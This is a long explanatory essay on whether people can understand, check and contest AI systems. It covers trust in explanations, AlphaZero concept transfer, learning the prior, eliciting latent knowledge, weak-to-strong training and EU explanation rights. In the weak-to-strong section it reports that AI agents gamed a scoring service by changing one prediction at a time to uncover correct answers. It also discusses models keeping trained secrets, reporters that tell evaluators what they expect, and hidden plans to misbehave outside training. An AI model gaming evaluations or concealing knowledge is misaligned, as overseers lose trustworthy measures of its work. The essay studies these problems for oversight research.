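An explanation can mislead people even if everything in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unfair model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 per cent of the time. The unfair model is right less often, 93.7 per cent of the time, but that figure sounds impressive on its own.

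The 83 participants each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group received only basic information about the candidates and the model. A second also saw the model's accuracy figures. A third saw charts of each candidate's grades and test scores as well, along with the real exam results of similar candidates. The information was accurate but didn't reveal the rule.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others, and also followed its errors more often. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem concerning race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other two groups. Nobody fully identified the rule. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly on most of the direct questions about fairness, so the evidence that the groups acted differently is stronger than the evidence that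 they thought differently of the model.

The rule has only two conditions, so the participants could have understood it, but they had no way to test for it. If they could have changed a Black man's recorded race and run the model again, they would have seen the prediction switch from fail to pass. Instead, they saw eight fixed cases and a lot of information about things the model ignored.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI system's answers from 1 to 7. Right answers came with sound explanations, and wrong answers came with incorrect explanations written to sound convincing. Participants said they based about 65 per cent of their ratings on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, so the explanations barely helped people tell them apart. When participants relied on what they already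 knew, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

Participants chose what to rely on, so the people who used their own knowledge were probably the ones who had some. Rating trust is also different from making a decision. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an explanation can make up for not knowing the subject. An engineer who knows how steel corrodes may notice that an explanation of a rank makes no sense, but the town council probably won't.

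### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If people catch errors with what they already know, one remedy is to teach them more, and the system itself may have something to teach. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to something in its network, although nobody had put them there. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans don't:

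1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The concepts behind such moves are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero judged best and several that it judged worse.
3. They recorded the network's activations after each move in these sequences.
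4. They looked for a simple pattern in the activations that was stronger in the best sequence than in the others.

In mathematical terms, they looked for a list of numbers v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t in the better and the worse sequence. To compute v · z, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results to get a score for how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. For example, if z⁺ is (3, 5) and z⁻ is (1, 5), v can be (1, 0), because only the first number differs. A working version also has to exclude an all-zero v, which meets the condition but represents no concept. For plans that succeed by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

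This produced many candidates, most of them useless. Some applied to only one position, and others were concepts people already had. Schut and colleagues therefore added two filters.

The first test was whether another program could learn the concept. They found more positions that fitted v and took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

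The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct v from patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produce, and then from patterns in those that AlphaZero's own games produce:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. But the novelty score measures what people play, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely dare to use could also pass as new.

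The pupils were four of the world's best players. In the 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the acknowledgements name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles alone, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new ones. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

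| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a puzzle for one of the concepts they had to learn, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the extra move is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

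Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term and defensive goals, though they admit that the description may not capture it fully. The description would also fit much of good chess, so it is hard to see how anyone could use it to pick AlphaZero's move.

### How much the grandmasters learned

All four players improved, but this would happen by luck one time in sixteen if each player were equally likely to do better or worse. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, which we would also expect if luck had strongly affected the first scores.

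The results by concept are somewhat stronger evidence than the results by player. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes in that pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With that larger error, the gain is still probably real, though much less certain than it would be with an error of 0.12.

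Even a real gain wouldn't show that the players had learned the particular concepts. They may have learned only that the puzzles had strange answers and begun to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they look for unusual ideas all the time. A control group could have tested this by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with a program as the student, but not with people. They had only four players, each learning different concepts, so they had nobody to spare for a control group, and they call the study a proof of concept.

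### Giving a machine's concept a name

Chess players can learn a new concept from positions because they already learn that way, but people in other fields may need a word for it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted only the list for each new word.

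To teach a word for "one sentence long", for example, they added a request for that kind of answer to hundreds of questions and paired the questions with one-sentence answers. They adjusted the word's numbers until the model tended to produce such answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant. The model had never seen a definition, so the researchers needed a way to check the one it generated. They put the definition into a new request in place of the word and measured

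(change in behaviour with the definition) / (change shown in the training examples)

The new words produced an average of 92 per cent of the intended change across seven simple concepts. The model's longer definitions produced 83 per cent, and the first synonym it offered produced only 25 per cent. For the concept of using the word "like" very often, the new word produced the full change, but the definition produced only 32 per cent of it. The model could therefore apply this concept much better than it could define it.

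When the researchers asked the model for other words for "one sentence long", one especially odd suggestion was "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work as synonyms for language models but not for people.

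A definition can therefore pass this test without helping a human reader. For the concept of deliberately wrong answers, the model's definition produced a stronger effect than the training examples. One version describes truncated sentences and missing words, "like a digital shrug". Few people would guess from this that it means incorrect answers. To find out whether a definition helps people, researchers would have to ask people to use it to pick out the answers that fit.

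The researchers also already had these concepts, such as brevity and flattery. But they trained one word for a concept without an ordinary name, answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. That is closer to the bridge system's case, where nobody knows in advance what the word should mean. If engineers could isolate part of the system's principle, they could call it "north-joint risk" or "factor 7" and start collecting examples. A name would let them discuss the concept and disagree about which bridges it fits, even before anyone could define it.

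### What someone can challenge without being able to state the principle

A grandmaster who had mastered the bishop concept but couldn't explain it could still challenge single moves, by saying that the idea doesn't work in this position and playing it out to prove it. They could also recognise the kinds of positions in which AlphaZero is likely to use the idea, which helps a lot in looking for its faults.

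One of the study's failures shows how such a challenge might go. In a final puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's calculations, White then keeps advancing the pawn, which leaves the rook badly placed. The study counted the grandmaster's choice as wrong, but the player had raised a specific objection that anyone could check, and it could be answered from AlphaZero's calculations without anybody stating the concept. According to Schut and colleagues, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so some of the wrong answers may have been reasoned disagreements.

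Challenging the concept in general is harder. A player who claims that it fails whenever Black still has both bishops needs words for the exceptions, though not for the concept itself. A player who can't describe even the exceptions can only give examples. Other strong players may come to see the point from these, but everyone else has to trust the player or wait for the results of the games.

Another difficulty is that the grandmasters' lessons and final test both treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, but people who learn this way may pick up a system's mistakes along with its insights. Someone who learned Go entirely by copying KataGo would probably misjudge large rings of stones, as KataGo does.

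The same could happen to the road authority's engineers. If they studied thousands of bridges with the system's ranks beside them, they might learn to rank bridges as it does. But if the system favours bridges near the depot, they might come to feel that those bridges look worse, and mistake the feeling for expertise. It would be safer to teach them with the inspectors' findings and to include in the final test bridges that the system ranked badly wrong. If the engineers make the same mistakes as the system on those bridges, they cannot challenge it about them, however well they have learned its principle.

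## Trusting a principle on cases nobody can check

The road authority can correct both its engineers and its system because inspectors eventually drill into the bridges. Some questions can't be checked this way. Suppose the authority asks which bridges will become unsafe within forty years, so it can decide now which to rebuild. It will learn the answer for the bridges it leaves alone only decades after it has spent the money, and it will never learn the answer for those it rebuilds, because nobody can find out when a demolished bridge would have failed.

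The authority does know what happened to 1,000 old bridges in its records. Any trust it places in the forty-year ranking has to carry over from those cases.

### Letting people choose between principles

Several principles can fit the same record equally well, as the salt and depot examples showed. Suppose that "bridges with worn joints fail first" and "bridges with long inspection reports fail first" fit the 1,000 old cases equally well, because inspectors used to write at length about worn joints. Ordinary training may teach the AI either principle.

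In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed letting human judgement decide, an idea called learning the prior. (A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence.) Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes a simplified version:

1. A search program proposes a principle z, written so that people can read it.
2. A person judges how plausible z is before seeing the records. This is P(z).
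3. For each old bridge, a person reads its file x, assumes that z is true, and judges how likely the actual outcome y was. This is P(y | x, z).
4. The program looks for the z with the highest score:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

5. People use the winning z to predict what will happen to the new bridges.

Nobody has time to answer all these questions for every candidate, so models learn to imitate people's answers. But the models only imitate judgements on the kinds of cases people have given examples of. A person applying z does the generalizing from old bridges to new ones.

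Say that people find the joint principle nine times as plausible as the report principle, and that under either one they give a probability of 0.8 to what actually happened to each bridge. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Worn joints | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, log P(z) | log 0.9 = −0.11 | log 0.1 = −2.30 |
| Fit to 1,000 cases | 1,000 × log 0.8 = −223.14 | −223.14 |
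| Total | −223.25 | −225.45 |

The difference of 2.2 comes entirely from the plausibility ratings. Now the authority takes over 500 bridges from a neighbouring region, where inspectors keep all their reports short. The joint principle puts a bridge with badly worn joints near the top of the rebuilding list, but the report principle puts it near the bottom. Nobody will learn for decades which was right, so the choice between them rests only on the nine-to-one plausibility rating.

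A rating this mild matters only when the candidates fit the record almost equally well. If the report principle gave each outcome a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.80, it would gain 1,000 × log(0.81/0.80), or 12.4, and win by odds of more than 27,000 to 1. This could easily happen, because inspectors may write more about bridges that worry them for reasons they never record. The length of a report would then predict failure wherever those inspectors work. To handle this, the candidates would have to include principles with a stated scope, such as "long reports are a warning sign only where inspectors write freely". People could then judge whether the principle should hold in the new region, as well as whether it held in the old one.

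### Plausibility in place of evidence

When outcomes are available, understanding a principle mostly helps people think of a good test. Without outcomes, they have to judge the principle by whether it seems plausible, so they need to know what it is and have some idea why it would work. For example, worn joints could plausibly matter because they let water reach the steel, but the length of a document has no effect on steel. People can make this judgment without knowing how a machine computes the ranking.

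Their judgement may be wrong. An engineer might wrongly decide, for example, that fresh paint isn't a warning sign. Enough recorded outcomes would correct that mistake, but without them it ends up in the forty-year ranking. People are also bad at putting probabilities on even simple claims, and it isn't clear how anyone should rate a principle made up of several hundred claims that affect one another.

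Learning the prior avoids one weakness of self-reports, which may not match how a system decides. People make the predictions from z, so a z that sounds good but leaves out what matters will fit the old cases badly and won't be selected.

### When the best principle is too large to read

One objection is that the best principle may be impossible to write in a form anyone could read. Barnes accepts that writing down everything an image classifier has learned would take an extremely long text, and that explaining how proteins fold might be harder still. A principle made of 300 small cues about bridges could have the same problem.

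If z is merely long, AI assistants could find the relevant passages, or two systems could debate what follows from it and quote only short pieces to a person. The person would then depend on the assistants or the debate. Finding the best long text is also hard, because a program can't improve text through many tiny adjustments, as it can with a model's weights. Barnes suggests having people propose candidate texts and training a model to imitate how they do it.

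When knowledge can't be put into words at all, z could be a neural network with written labels on its parts. In Barnes's dog-breed example, neuron 327 might be labelled as detecting dog ears. Such labels could help even a blind person classify photographs. Written instructions would have to explain how to find an edge by comparing pixels, but the labelled network would do that itself, so the person could reason about ears, tails and fluffy coats.

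A label can be false, though. If every husky in the training pictures stands on snow, a snow detector labeled "husky" works perfectly on them. Barnes argues in reply that people judge the plausibility of the network and its labels together. Someone who saw that the "husky" part responded only to snow would rate the combination very implausible. It remains unclear what labels would let a person follow a large network well enough to judge it.

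A readable z may predict worse than an opaque system. Christiano acknowledged that people who have only read z may do worse than someone who has practised on the data for years. The authority might therefore have to choose between a principle it has reason to trust in the new region and a system with a better record in the old one. Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

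### Asking the system what it knows

If people can't read the principle, perhaps they can ask for the facts it relies on. The seller could give a language model access to the bridge system's internal calculations and train it to answer questions such as "Is the main cable sound?" The training examples would be bridges where inspectors have opened the cables.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports what the system's internal calculations represent, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to people. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes these names from a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues. The problem of getting a direct translator instead of a human simulator is called eliciting latent knowledge.

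Suppose a cable is rusting inside its sheath. The photographs show no damage, but the system has detected the rust from tiny shifts in the road surface. The direct translator reports that the cable is rusting, but the human simulator reports that it is sound, because any engineer with the same file would say so. In the training cases, people know the right answer, so both reporters give it and get full marks. If people's answers contain mistakes, the human simulator can score higher by repeating them. When 2 per cent of the inspectors' answers are wrong, a perfect translator scores 98 per cent, while a perfect simulator can score 100.

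One response is to look for the knowledge inside the model without using human answers. In 2022 Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth does. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites an argument that such searches often miss the model's knowledge because they find other prominent patterns instead. An engineer's beliefs can also be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone can't distinguish the translator from the simulator.

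Another approach is to practise on secrets that researchers have planted. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a weaker model tried to identify a secret that a more capable model had been trained to keep. On ordinary prompts, it succeeded more often when it also received information from tools that examine the capable model's internals. The same kind of information taken from the capable model before this training gave no benefit, so the tools were detecting something specific to the secret. The researchers could mark the answers because they knew the secret, but nobody can mark answers about a fact that only the system has worked out.

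*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a third approach, telling a model during training how well informed its evaluator is. For the bridges, the model would learn what satisfies a reviewer who has only photographs, then one who can also tap the steel, then one who can drill. The authority would then ask it for the answer that would satisfy an ideal reviewer. This training rewards the model for distinguishing between levels of evidence, but people also can't check whether it extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator they can provide.

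### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can at least stage the problem in a form they can score. In weak-to-strong training, a small model plays the part of the people and a larger one plays the system that knows more:

1. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, but it still makes many mistakes.
2. The small model labels new cases.
3. The large model trains on those labels, mistakes included.
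4. Another copy of the large model trains on the correct answers, to show what it could have achieved.

The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 80 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, a score of 0.75. A student that, like the human simulator, copied all its teacher's mistakes would score 0.

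Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts that their strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors. One theoretical explanation is that the strong model can't fit its supervisor's mistakes, perhaps because they follow no pattern it can easily learn. This is less reassuring when human mistakes do follow a pattern. For example, engineers who look at photographs of a cable with hidden rust will all make the same mistake, and a strong model could easily learn it.

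Later work has tried to make better use of weak teachers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) skips labels that would probably do harm, and gets better results than methods that use every label. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, whose quality varies more on unfamiliar cases. It typically gave the most weight to the best teacher, although it wasn't given information about which one was best. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a teacher close to the student in size helped more than a much smaller one, which is less encouraging because people may one day be in the position of the much smaller teacher.

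*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, supplemented the weak labels with evidence that doesn't depend on the teacher being right. It searched for a truth-like pattern inside the student and favoured confident judgements that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

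The agents still depended on correct answers to succeed. They couldn't see the answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that reported how much of the gap they had recovered. No student trained on the correct answers, but the agents used scores based on them to decide which methods to keep. The road authority could not choose methods this way for its forty-year ranking. Some agents also changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer for that case.

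Better evidence comes from tasks the agents had not used to develop their methods. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own judgements well enough. So a student can come close to its ceiling when researchers have an answer key to guide the search for a method, but it is hard to predict whether the method will work elsewhere.

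### Experts who know only what is wrong

A teacher may not know the right answer but still be sure that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be certain that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to measure a system's accuracy from such judgements.

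Suppose the system names one of four causes for each sagging bridge: rust, metal fatigue, overloading or moving foundations. No engineer can judge all four, but the authority has a specialist in each. For each bridge, it picks a specialist at random and asks whether the actual cause is in their field. A "yes" identifies the cause, and a "no" rules out one of the four.

Now take only the bridges where the specialist said no. Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of these bridges for which the system avoided the excluded option. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this was the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). So

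1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the specialists exclude one cause for each of 1,000 bridges and the system had named the excluded cause for 100 of them, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with any of the bridges.

Each of these judgements carries less information than a full answer, so the authority needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, about 3.9 times here, to get an equally precise estimate. An error of one percentage point in q also becomes an error of three points in A with four options and fifteen points with sixteen.

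Yin and colleagues tested the formula on judgements generated from known answers, not collected from real specialists. When a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, the formula estimated its accuracy at 68.8 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent from ordinary answers. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the formula's estimate was 10.8 per cent, compared with 19.4, and its standard deviation of about 16 points made it too imprecise to be useful. Combining a few ordinary answers with many exclusions worked better. They also used the exclusions to guide an automatic search for ways of combining AI models, and the resulting combinations beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

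The method works only if the right answer is on the list. If a bridge is sagging for a reason no engineer has thought of, the chosen specialist will correctly say no, and the authority will record an ordinary exclusion. The authority could guard against this by asking all four specialists about some bridges. If all four said no, that would show the list is missing a cause. Partitioned supervision lets people check some cases that no single expert could, but it can't help with the forty-year question, where no specialist can confidently rule anything out.

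### Explanations for machines

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano heads, wants to drop the requirement that people can understand the explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* describes explanations, written in a formal language, that might be as large as the neural network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate something people care about, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

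The center gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose each has a chance of one in a million and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random cases would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately would take about three million. That would make it much easier to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in a track record.

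The estimates have to be "mechanistic", which the center does not formally define. Roughly, the algorithm may never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and the explanation gives reason to expect an average output of 0. The algorithm runs 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on the track record would guess that the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 cases with the rest. If the output is always 1, the center expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and the algorithm needs that explanation before it may change its estimate.

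This standard suits cases that nobody can check, since it bases trust on how the network works rather than on its past success. People would still have to define a catastrophe and have reason to trust the algorithm. Unlike Lean's kernel, the algorithm would not have to verify the explanation it receives. It would rely on the explanation because another algorithm had built it by tracking the network's training.

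The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of certain wide networks without running them. For the same amount of computing, it is more accurate than running the networks on random inputs. But these networks have random weights, so they contain no learned principle to explain. In June 2026, the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledged that the center did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The center had also put aside most of its work on detecting when a network produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, because nobody had managed to state that goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.

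Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a worry about behaviour that appears only outside training. An explanation of limited size has to focus on what matters for the network's performance in training. A plan to misbehave later contributes nothing to that performance, so the explanation could omit it, and it is unclear how to make the explanation include the plan without also including every other detail irrelevant to that performance. According to a 2026 reply, ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

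Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which he considers very likely, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He puts the center's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

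## When people are owed reasons

Suppose the road authority became certain that its forty-year ranking was accurate. The town ranked 3,950th could still object that nobody told it a computer was involved, that the ranking counts traffic but not the school across the river, or that an authority spending public money should be able to give its reasons. More evidence of accuracy would not resolve these objections, because they are about whether the authority is entitled to impose the ranking on the town.

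Most of the law on this question concerns decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a phone contract.

### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically and concluded that she could not afford it. When she tried to find out why, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, so the explanation did not fit the refusal.

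The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes alone. It generally also lets them contest such a decision and have a human review it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the main purpose of the information is to let people contest the decision, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore give a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty.

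The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. With an opaque system, that requirement can conflict with the demand for brevity. A short statement about drainage and age is not fully faithful if it predicts only 85 per cent of the bridge system's choices, but the faithful alternative, a list of the system's weights, is useless to the reader. As a way around this conflict, the Court said that the Vienna court hearing the case could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result.

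The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must be able to check that the explanation is true. Its expert wanted her to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list may contain other people's data or trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company objecting on those grounds must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow this blanket rule. The customer may still have to rely on a judge to check the explanation for her.

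### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can demand from the organisation that used the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

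The right covers only the "high-risk" systems in one of the Act's annexes, which include systems used in hiring and education. It excludes those for critical infrastructure, which include some systems for managing road traffic, so it might not cover the bridge ranking. The GDPR wouldn't help the town either, because a bridge's file isn't personal data. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, according to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc.

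Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed those rules in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes the amendments. Until December 2027, the right in Article 86 depends on a category whose rules are not yet in force. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended timetable but doesn't explain how the right works in the meantime.

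Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### Finding the smallest change

Statements such as "with 2,000 more income you would have been accepted" are called counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without opening the black box. A program changes the entries in a person's file, runs the system again and looks for the smallest change that gives the desired answer:

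minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

Here x is the real file, x′ is the altered one, f is the system, and d measures how different the two files are.

Suppose a bank's system has learned to accept applicants whose income minus twice their debt is at least 12,000 euros, and nobody at the bank knows this. The system rejects an applicant with an income of 28,000 euros and a debt of 9,000, because 28,000 − 18,000 = 10,000. It would have accepted them with 2,000 euros more income or 1,000 euros less debt. Which of these they are given as the explanation depends on how the bank chose to measure the size of a change. The change in debt is smaller in euros, but the change in income is smaller as a share of the present figure, at 7 per cent against 11.

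Both statements are certain to be true of the system because the program has run the system on the altered files, whereas a self-report might be false. But neither statement reveals the rule or shows whether it is a good one.

Wachter and colleagues thought that these explanations would also help people contest decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) find this only partly true. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time. The advice to earn 2,000 more may be excellent recourse, but it gives the applicant no grounds for contesting the decision. People who want to contest a decision often need information about things they can't change, such as their age or race, and a program designed for recourse will leave that information out.

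### Which challenges these explanations support

Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for contesting a decision. The information has to show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to justify overturning the decision.

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an employer's system would have offered someone an interview had they been white, with everything else in their file unchanged, that alone can justify a demand for review. This holds even if race was not the main reason for the decision and a smaller change would also have altered the result.

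The case of Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, is harder. Employers turned him down for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have led to an interview. Behm would still have had to show that his disorder lowered his results and that it did not matter for the work. Reports from his past jobs helped with the second point, but another applicant with the same results might have had none.

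Discrimination can also depend on combinations of characteristics. For example, a woman who is not white might have 7 of the 10 points needed for an interview, in a system that adds 2 points for being white and 2 for being a man. Changing either entry gives her 9 points, which is still a rejection, but changing both gives her 11, so testing race and sex separately would not reveal the discrimination. With k such characteristics, each with one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to try, or 1,023 for ten characteristics. Even trying every combination can miss discrimination if the system relies on a proxy. In a segregated city, a postcode can indicate a person's race, and changing the entry for race does not change the postcode.

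A rule that is sensible in general may also not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital system that is 95 per cent accurate and predicts that a patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that the prediction would have been different if Yaojun were not vegan. That is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, and so has a good argument that the prediction is among the 5 per cent the system gets wrong. To make this argument, Yaojun has to know how diet, iron, anaemia and thalassaemia are connected. Many patients would see nothing to object to in the same explanation.

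Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the records. Suppose a clerical error makes the bank's records show that the applicant owes 9,000 euros instead of 7,500. The applicant will notice that something is wrong if the bank says "with a debt of 8,000 or less, you would have been accepted", but not if it says "with 2,000 more income". Showing applicants their files and asking whether the figures are correct would be simpler and more reliable.

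In all these cases, people need the right counterfactual, and the organisation chooses which one to give them. It may prefer one that doesn't expose a mistake. Huang and Grote's main remedy is to let people ask the system their own questions, several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The bridge town could then ask what its rank would be if the bridge stood next to the depot. If the answer were 900th instead of 3,950th, the town would have a strong case for review, even if nobody had stated the principle.

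This seems an improvement, because it lets the people with the most reason to find a fault look for one. They face the same difficulty as the auditors of language models, who often had good evidence but didn't think of the right guess. The number of questions also has to be limited, since enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a system decides may manipulate their own files, which is easier for those who are already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and manipulation is worth accepting. They also assume that the computer decides alone. If an official makes the final decision, the person must also find out how the official used the system's output.

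### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

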